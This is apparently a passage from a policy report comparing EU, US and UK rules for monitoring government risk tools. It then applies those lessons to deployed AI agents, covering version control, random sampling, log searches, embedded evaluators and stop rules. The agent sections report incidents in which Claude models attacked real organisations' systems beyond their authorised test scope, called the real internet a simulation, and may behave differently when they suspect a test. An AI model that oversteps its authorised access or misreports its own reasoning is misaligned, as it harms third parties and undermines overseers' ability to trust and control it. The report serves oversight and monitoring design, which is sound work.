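In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It counts a use as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Individual risk assessments in law enforcement are presumed to be high-impact. The definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, but it doesn't exclude a system for having few parameters. OxRec would very likely meet that definition.

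Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for high-impact uses. They must test the system before launch in conditions that reflect its real use, complete an impact assessment, and have someone who didn't work on the system review it. After launch they must keep monitoring it, and the monitoring should be able to detect changes to the system, its data or the setting in which staff use it. This is more specific than anything in Article 26 of the EU's Act. Agencies must also train staff and offer people a way to appeal.

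If a high-impact use doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop it safely. Most of the withdrawn tools lacked a stop rule similar to this one. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the required practices in writing, on the grounds that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must review each waiver every year and report it to the budget office. The agency that runs the tool therefore also judges whether it complies and can excuse it if it doesn't. The public mostly sees the agency's yearly list of its AI uses, in which the agency reports on its own compliance and doesn't have to publish its test results.

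The memorandum would not have applied to most of the American tools described so far. Allegheny's tool belongs to a county, Chicago's list and PredPol to city police forces, and MiDAS and Rapid Safety Feedback to states. The Border Patrol's licence-plate programme is federal, so it is the most likely to be covered, unless the agency claims an exemption such as the one for national security systems.

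### Britain: a register entry and a right to object

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments, and some of the public bodies attached to them, to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The form has fields for the model's version, performance and maintenance. A department that updated these honestly would give outsiders a basic change log. But the requirement is government policy, not law, it doesn't cover councils or local police forces, and departments can withhold fields, as DWP did with the version number of its advances model.

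Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions about people entirely by computer, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Previously, they could do so only in a few situations, such as with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that does this must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human look at it.

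These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. They would cover a system like Michigan's when the computer alone decided that people had committed fraud. They wouldn't cover a tool like OxRec, or DWP's advances model, because an employee decides each advances case. They also rely on the affected person to object, which worked badly in Michigan because many people never received proper notice.

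The closest thing Britain has to a legal duty to monitor is the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to keep considering how their work affects groups such as women and ethnic minorities. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this requirement because the force had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. An agency that never checks its tool's error rates by group is taking a legal risk, whether or not anyone calls the tool AI.

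### Three failures under three regimes

The table assumes that every duty is fully in force and covers the tool, which is generous to all three regimes.

| Failure | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two formulas swapped in the software | Provider's accuracy checks before launch: probably, if they test the live software | Testing before launch and independent review: probably, on the same condition | None |
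| Version changed without announcement | Registration of substantial modifications: for large changes, but hidden from the public for police tools | Monitoring for changes: yes, inside the agency | Transparency record: only if the department updates it and fills in the version |
| No random sample of unflagged cases | None that names it; provider monitoring could be read to require it | None that names it | None |

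Of these failures, the new rules are most likely to catch the swap, but only if a supervisor asks for results from the running software, broken down by whether people had been detained. Otherwise, the probation service could have submitted the developers' study as its evidence of accuracy, although that study tested the formula and not the service's software. EU supervisors can demand source code if documents and tests prove insufficient, which is roughly the access the Dutch inspectors needed. They have no duty to use this power on a tool that nobody has complained about. Britain's equality duty wouldn't help much either, since having been in prison is not a protected characteristic.

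In the EU, the requirements for a new version depend largely on whether the change is "substantial", which the Act defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose. Chicago's move from counting people's arrested associates to using their own records would surely qualify. Allegheny's decision to raise the top score for a "low-risk" call from 10 to 12 changed the recommendation for some families, but it might not qualify, especially if the original paperwork had mentioned that thresholds could move. A deployer that makes a substantial modification itself also takes over all the provider's duties, which gives it a reason to describe its changes as minor. The American rule has no such threshold, but an agency can comply by noticing the change, without telling anyone outside the agency.

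No regime clearly requires a random sample, though without one an agency can't learn how much its tool misses. An agency could satisfy every item on the American list using only the cases its fraud model had flagged. The EU's duty to analyse "relevant" performance data is broad enough for a supervisor to insist on a random sample, but a provider could just as easily argue that investigation results are relevant enough.

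The Commission could settle this through its template for monitoring plans, without another change to the law. The template is due in September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties begin. The Commission could use it to ask providers how they will learn what happened to people the tool did not flag, and on what date someone outside the development team last compared the live software with the validated formula.

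## Which lessons carry over to monitoring deployed AI agents?

A risk tool gives a score to a member of staff, who does the rest of the work. An AI agent does more of the work itself, using an AI model and software tools to carry out a task in several steps. A benefits agency's agent might read a claimant's letter about a rent increase, look up the tenancy record, work out the new payment, change it, reply to the claimant and close the case.

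There is little settled guidance on monitoring deployed AI agents. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that most AI risk-management standards predate general-purpose models, whose abilities depend on how people prompt them and which tools the models can use. They leave monitoring out of their own survey to keep its scope manageable. Rao and colleagues left open the question of who is responsible for monitoring, and that question involves at least two organisations when an agency gets its agent's model from a supplier.

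The most detailed public accounts of agents going wrong in 2026 come from AI companies' own tests, not from public agencies, so the benefits cases below are invented.

### How an agent differs from a score

| | Risk tool | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A score or category | Any mix of payments, letters and changes to records |
| Same case run twice | Same score | Possibly different steps and a different result |
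| What makes up a version | Model, inputs, thresholds, rules of use | Model, instructions, tools, permissions, reference documents |
| Record of each case | Inputs and a score, if the deployer keeps them | Every step, if the deployer keeps them |
| Time before a mistake can show | Often years | Often days |

The last two rows favour the agent. An employee can find out tomorrow whether the agent entered the right rent.

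An agent has more chances to go wrong than a risk tool. If an agent takes 12 steps to finish each task, and each step has an independent 1% chance of failing, about 11% of tasks will involve at least one failure.

### Does the running system match the tested one?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that its Claude AI models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. A fuller assessment by Anthropic in September added a fourth incident. The models had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computer. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's.

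The Dutch probation service made a similar mistake with OxRec, because its documents described a different system from the one its staff used. A small test would have exposed the difference in both cases. Someone could have tried to open a public web page from inside the test environment before running a model there.

A benefits agency can use reference-case tests to check its agent's permissions. A tester uses the agent's account to try actions that should fail, such as opening another department's records or making a test payment above the limit. The tests need no changes for this purpose because each attempt has only one right result, a refusal. The agency should repeat the tests whenever anyone changes the surrounding software.

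Testing the agent's behaviour takes more work. Two runs can take different steps and both be acceptable, so the tester has to compare end results by checking whether the payment is right, the letter is accurate, and other records were left alone. The tester also has to repeat each case, because a single run can make a model look more careful than it is. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When the company re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs.

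If an agent mishandles a particular case in one run out of ten, a single test will miss the problem 90% of the time. The tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An agent may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, so the agency has to review real cases as well.

Even a correct configuration doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, but the model took actions nobody had authorised.

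### More parts, and a supplier who can change them

Version records carry over too, but they need to cover much more. Anthropic's follow-up tests show how much difference the model alone can make. In an exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well the exercise reflects real use, but a customer who had measured the behaviour of Mythos 5 and then switched to 5.1 would have had a badly outdated figure.

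An agent's instructions also affect its behaviour. None of the original prompts said which systems the models were allowed to attack. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. A benefits agency that edits a paragraph of its agent's instructions has therefore made a new version of the agent, even if the edit seems trivial.

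The tools and documents an agent relies on can change without any change to the agent itself. If the housing department starts recording rent by the week instead of by the month, an agent that isn't told will miscalculate payments. Allegheny County had a similar problem when another agency's mental-health categories changed. An agent may be more exposed to such changes because it may draw on a dozen sources like this.

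Agencies often cannot archive an AI agent as fully as they can a risk tool. An agency can keep a risk tool's code and run the old version years later, but it can rerun a model hosted by a supplier only while the supplier keeps that model available. The contract should therefore require notice of any change and a period in which both the old and new models are available, so that staff can run them on the same cases before the switch. An agency that uses a model with published weights can keep its own copy, but it still has to archive the instructions and tool settings.

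The log should record the version of every part with each run. Saving up minor changes and introducing them together on a fixed date also helps, because if something changes every week, no version will last long enough for staff to measure its error rate.

### Two hundred clean cases out of ten thousand

Random review of outcomes carries over almost unchanged. Suppose the benefits agent closes 10,000 cases in a month, and staff re-examine 200 of them, chosen at random regardless of what the agent did, and find no errors.

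If an agency checks a random 200 of an agent's 10,000 cases and finds no errors, the agent may still have made some in the rest. If its error rate is p, the chance that 200 random cases are all correct is (1 − p)^200. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so 1.5% is the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer. The agency can be fairly confident that the agent got no more than about 150 of the 10,000 cases wrong.

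That may be good enough for small mistakes, such as payments that are a few pounds out, particularly if staff used to make more of them. Staff can learn very little from it about rare, severe ones. If the agent wrongly stopped all payments to ten people, the sample of 200 had only about an 18% chance of including any of them. To raise that chance to 95%, staff would have to re-examine about 2,600 cases. At half an hour per case, that would take 1,300 hours a month instead of 100. If the agent wrongly stopped payments to only one person, the sample of 200 had a 2% chance of including that case.

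The agency can find some of these errors with less work by using the log to list every case in which the agent stopped a payment. If there are 300, staff can check them all in 150 hours. But this check will miss the harm an agent does by failing to act. If a letter about a rent increase also mentions violence at home, and the agent only updates the rent, the log will look normal. Staff would find the error only by reading the letter, so the agency needs the random sample as well.

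The 1.5% bound holds only if staff spot every error in the cases they re-examine. If they spot only 80%, the bound rises to about 1.9%. Reviewers are likely to miss more if they start with the agent's tidy explanation, so they should decide the case from the claimant's documents before looking at what the agent did. The bound also covers only that month's cases. If the supplier changed the model halfway through, only about 100 of the sampled cases came from the new version, and the bound for that version is 3%.

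An agent can also make a correct payment after a mistake at an earlier step. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) shows why checking only the final answer can understate an agent's failures. Such a check counts the accepted runs that ended in a wrong answer, but not those that ended in a right answer despite an earlier failure. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, an agent pays 10 people the wrong amount. In another 40, it looks up the wrong flat, but the payment is right because both flats have the same rent. A reviewer who checks only the payments will find a failure rate of 1%, and one who reads the whole run will find 5%. The 40 claimants have lost nothing so far, so the agency should report the two figures separately. But if the rent on one of the flats changes, the same mistake will produce a wrong payment.

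### Searching 481 million transcripts

A random sample would have been almost useless for finding Anthropic's incidents. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step logs of model runs, in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agent it used for this search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident.

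The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The incidents involved seven runs, so if each run had one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 2% chance of including any of the seven.

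An agency could copy this approach on a smaller scale by searching all its logs for specific dangerous actions, including logs from cases it believes are safe. It should also test whether the search finds incidents the agency already knows about. Anthropic's wider scan passed a modest test of this kind when it found the four known incidents again. An agency without known incidents could add invented ones to its logs and count how many the search finds.

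Neither method can rule out further misses. If staff read 3,000 random transcripts from the 472 million that the first scan set aside and found no missed cases, the upper bound on the share of missed cases would still be 0.1%, or about 470,000 transcripts.

### Overrides when nobody else decides

Override data cannot be used to check an agent that closes cases on its own, because there is no staff decision to compare with the agent's output.

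The lesson carries over, with changes, to agents whose actions staff have to approve. A high approval rate is even harder to interpret than the 78% agreement between Dutch probation officers and OxRec, because an employee who approves a 12-step run with one click may have checked all 12 steps or none. The log should show which documents the employee opened and how long they spent on the case, though a long time doesn't guarantee careful reading.

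An agency can also count the cases the agent hands back, the actions staff later reverse and the complaints that succeed. These counts all leave out mistakes that nobody notices or wants to report.

A better substitute is to give staff a random sample of cases without showing them what the agent did, and then compare their decisions with the agent's. The same sample of 200 can be used, so this needn't cost more. When the decisions differ, a second employee should judge which was right, because the first may have made the mistake.

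The agent's own explanations can't replace this comparison. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. After re-running the models with altered evidence and examining their internal activity, it concluded in September that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. A benefits agency should be similarly cautious if its agent writes "address verified", and can check the log to see whether the agent opened the address record.

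AI agents' logs are fuller than anything the Dutch inspectors had for OxRec, but they can be too long to read. Each of the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The logs may also contain everything a claimant has told the agency, so keeping them longer makes a leak more harmful.

### What evaluators may see inside AI companies

The lesson about audit access carries over to AI agents, and in 2026 some evaluators of AI companies gained deeper access than most auditors of risk tools ever had. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams.

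The publication terms are unusually favourable to the evaluator, METR. According to the terms quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

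METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic used its redaction rights to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is better than the Universal Credit case, in which Britain's Independent Monitoring Authority could not publish what it had seen, but readers still can't check METR's reasoning.

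In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI names the four evaluators it chose for narrower projects: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a team will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

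OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall short of that promise. The terms he quotes support him, because each evaluator gets only the access that it and OpenAI agree its project needs. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. An evaluator can still use an employee's remark as a lead, much as the Dutch inspectors learned about OxRec partly from interviews with IT staff.

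Another weakness is that a company may pay its own evaluator. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. But Anthropic does pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

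Outside access proved useful before METR's investigation of the incidents had even begun. Anthropic had to list its records for METR, and while gathering them it found transcripts that its first search had missed. The agreement gives METR eight weeks to investigate, which the two parties can extend, and lets employees share confidential information.

A benefits agency could not learn from any of these arrangements whether its own agent works. An evaluator inside OpenAI sees the model, but not the agency's instructions, its tenancy database or its claimants. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that, at AI companies, many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. So the agency needs its own auditor, with access to complete runs, the agent's settings and a test copy of the system.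 The agency should get the supplier to agree to this access before signing the contract, because the supplier may hold some of the logs.

### How to stop an agent in the middle of a case

Stop rules carry over, but severe mistakes need a faster response than common ones. A rule based on counting errors in a sample still suits common mistakes. For severe ones, five working days is much too long to wait for a director's decision, since the agent could close more than 2,000 cases in that time. The software should immediately block certain actions, such as an attempt to stop more than 20 people's payments in an hour, and then alert someone who can switch the agent off.

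Anthropic's tests suggest that automatic blocks can work. The models in the incidents were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic normally attaches to its products. In tests on the three main incidents, the safeguards that come with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. Another set, designed to stop dangerous actions when Claude works autonomously, would have blocked two. However, Anthropic was testing the safeguards on incidents it already knew about.

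Opoku and Banahene propose a rule for stopping individual runs. The agency gives each step a risk score, for example a high one if the documents the agent found don't support its decision. It combines these into a score for the whole run, and sends runs above a threshold to a person. To choose the threshold, it takes a set of past runs that staff have audited and applies this condition:

(1 + accepted runs that failed) / (1 + all audited runs) ≤ target

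With 200 audited runs and a target of 2%, the agency can choose the highest threshold at which the agent would have completed no more than three faulty runs without human help. If new cases resemble the old ones, then on average no more than about 2% of all runs will be faulty and completed without human help. In experiments, the method kept this risk below the target, while a rule based only on the final answer could miss failures in earlier steps.

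That guarantee weakens when the cases, tools or model change. The proposed remedy gives more weight to the past runs that most resemble the current ones, but this leaves less evidence to rely on. If only 20 of the 200 audited runs resemble the new cases, the agency effectively has a sample of about 20. Even if none of those runs had failed, it couldn't meet a 2% target, because the lowest failure rate it could guarantee would be 1/21, or almost 5%. The agency would have to audit more runs or send more cases to staff.

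Stopping an agent can also cause harm because, unlike a probation service's risk tool, it may leave work half-finished. For example, it might have stopped a claimant's old payment but not yet started the new one. The agency therefore needs a list of unfinished runs and a way to undo or complete each by hand. It should test this before launch by switching the agent off during a batch of invented cases.

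### Who does the work when the agent is off?

Agencies that deploy agents need a working fallback just as much, and it is more expensive to provide. When the Dutch service suspended OxRec, its officers could still write their reports, but an agent may have taken over the whole job. If a person needs half an hour for each of the 10,000 monthly cases, the agency would need about 35 full-time employees to replace the agent. Once the people who used to do this work have left or moved to other jobs, a director who learns of a serious fault may feel unable to stop the agent.

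One precaution is to keep giving staff a random 5% of the cases, which is 500 a month, or about two full-time jobs. These employees would stay familiar with the rules and could train others in an emergency. The agency could also fairly compare their error rate with the AI agent's. But two experienced people can't quickly take over the work of 35, so the agency also has to decide which cases can wait. It might continue everyone's existing payments automatically for a month and have staff handle only new claims and emergencies.

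The agency can often restrict the agent instead of switching everything off. It can withdraw the agent's permission to stop payments but let it keep updating addresses, or have it prepare cases for staff to decide. The second option needs enough staff to read the cases properly, or they will approve whatever the agent suggests.

The agent also needs a way to hand back a single case. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company admits that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real. A benefits agency should test its agent on cases that it can't properly finish, such as a claim with a missing tenancy agreement. The agent passes if it leaves the payment unchanged and sends the case to a person who has time to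 deal with it.
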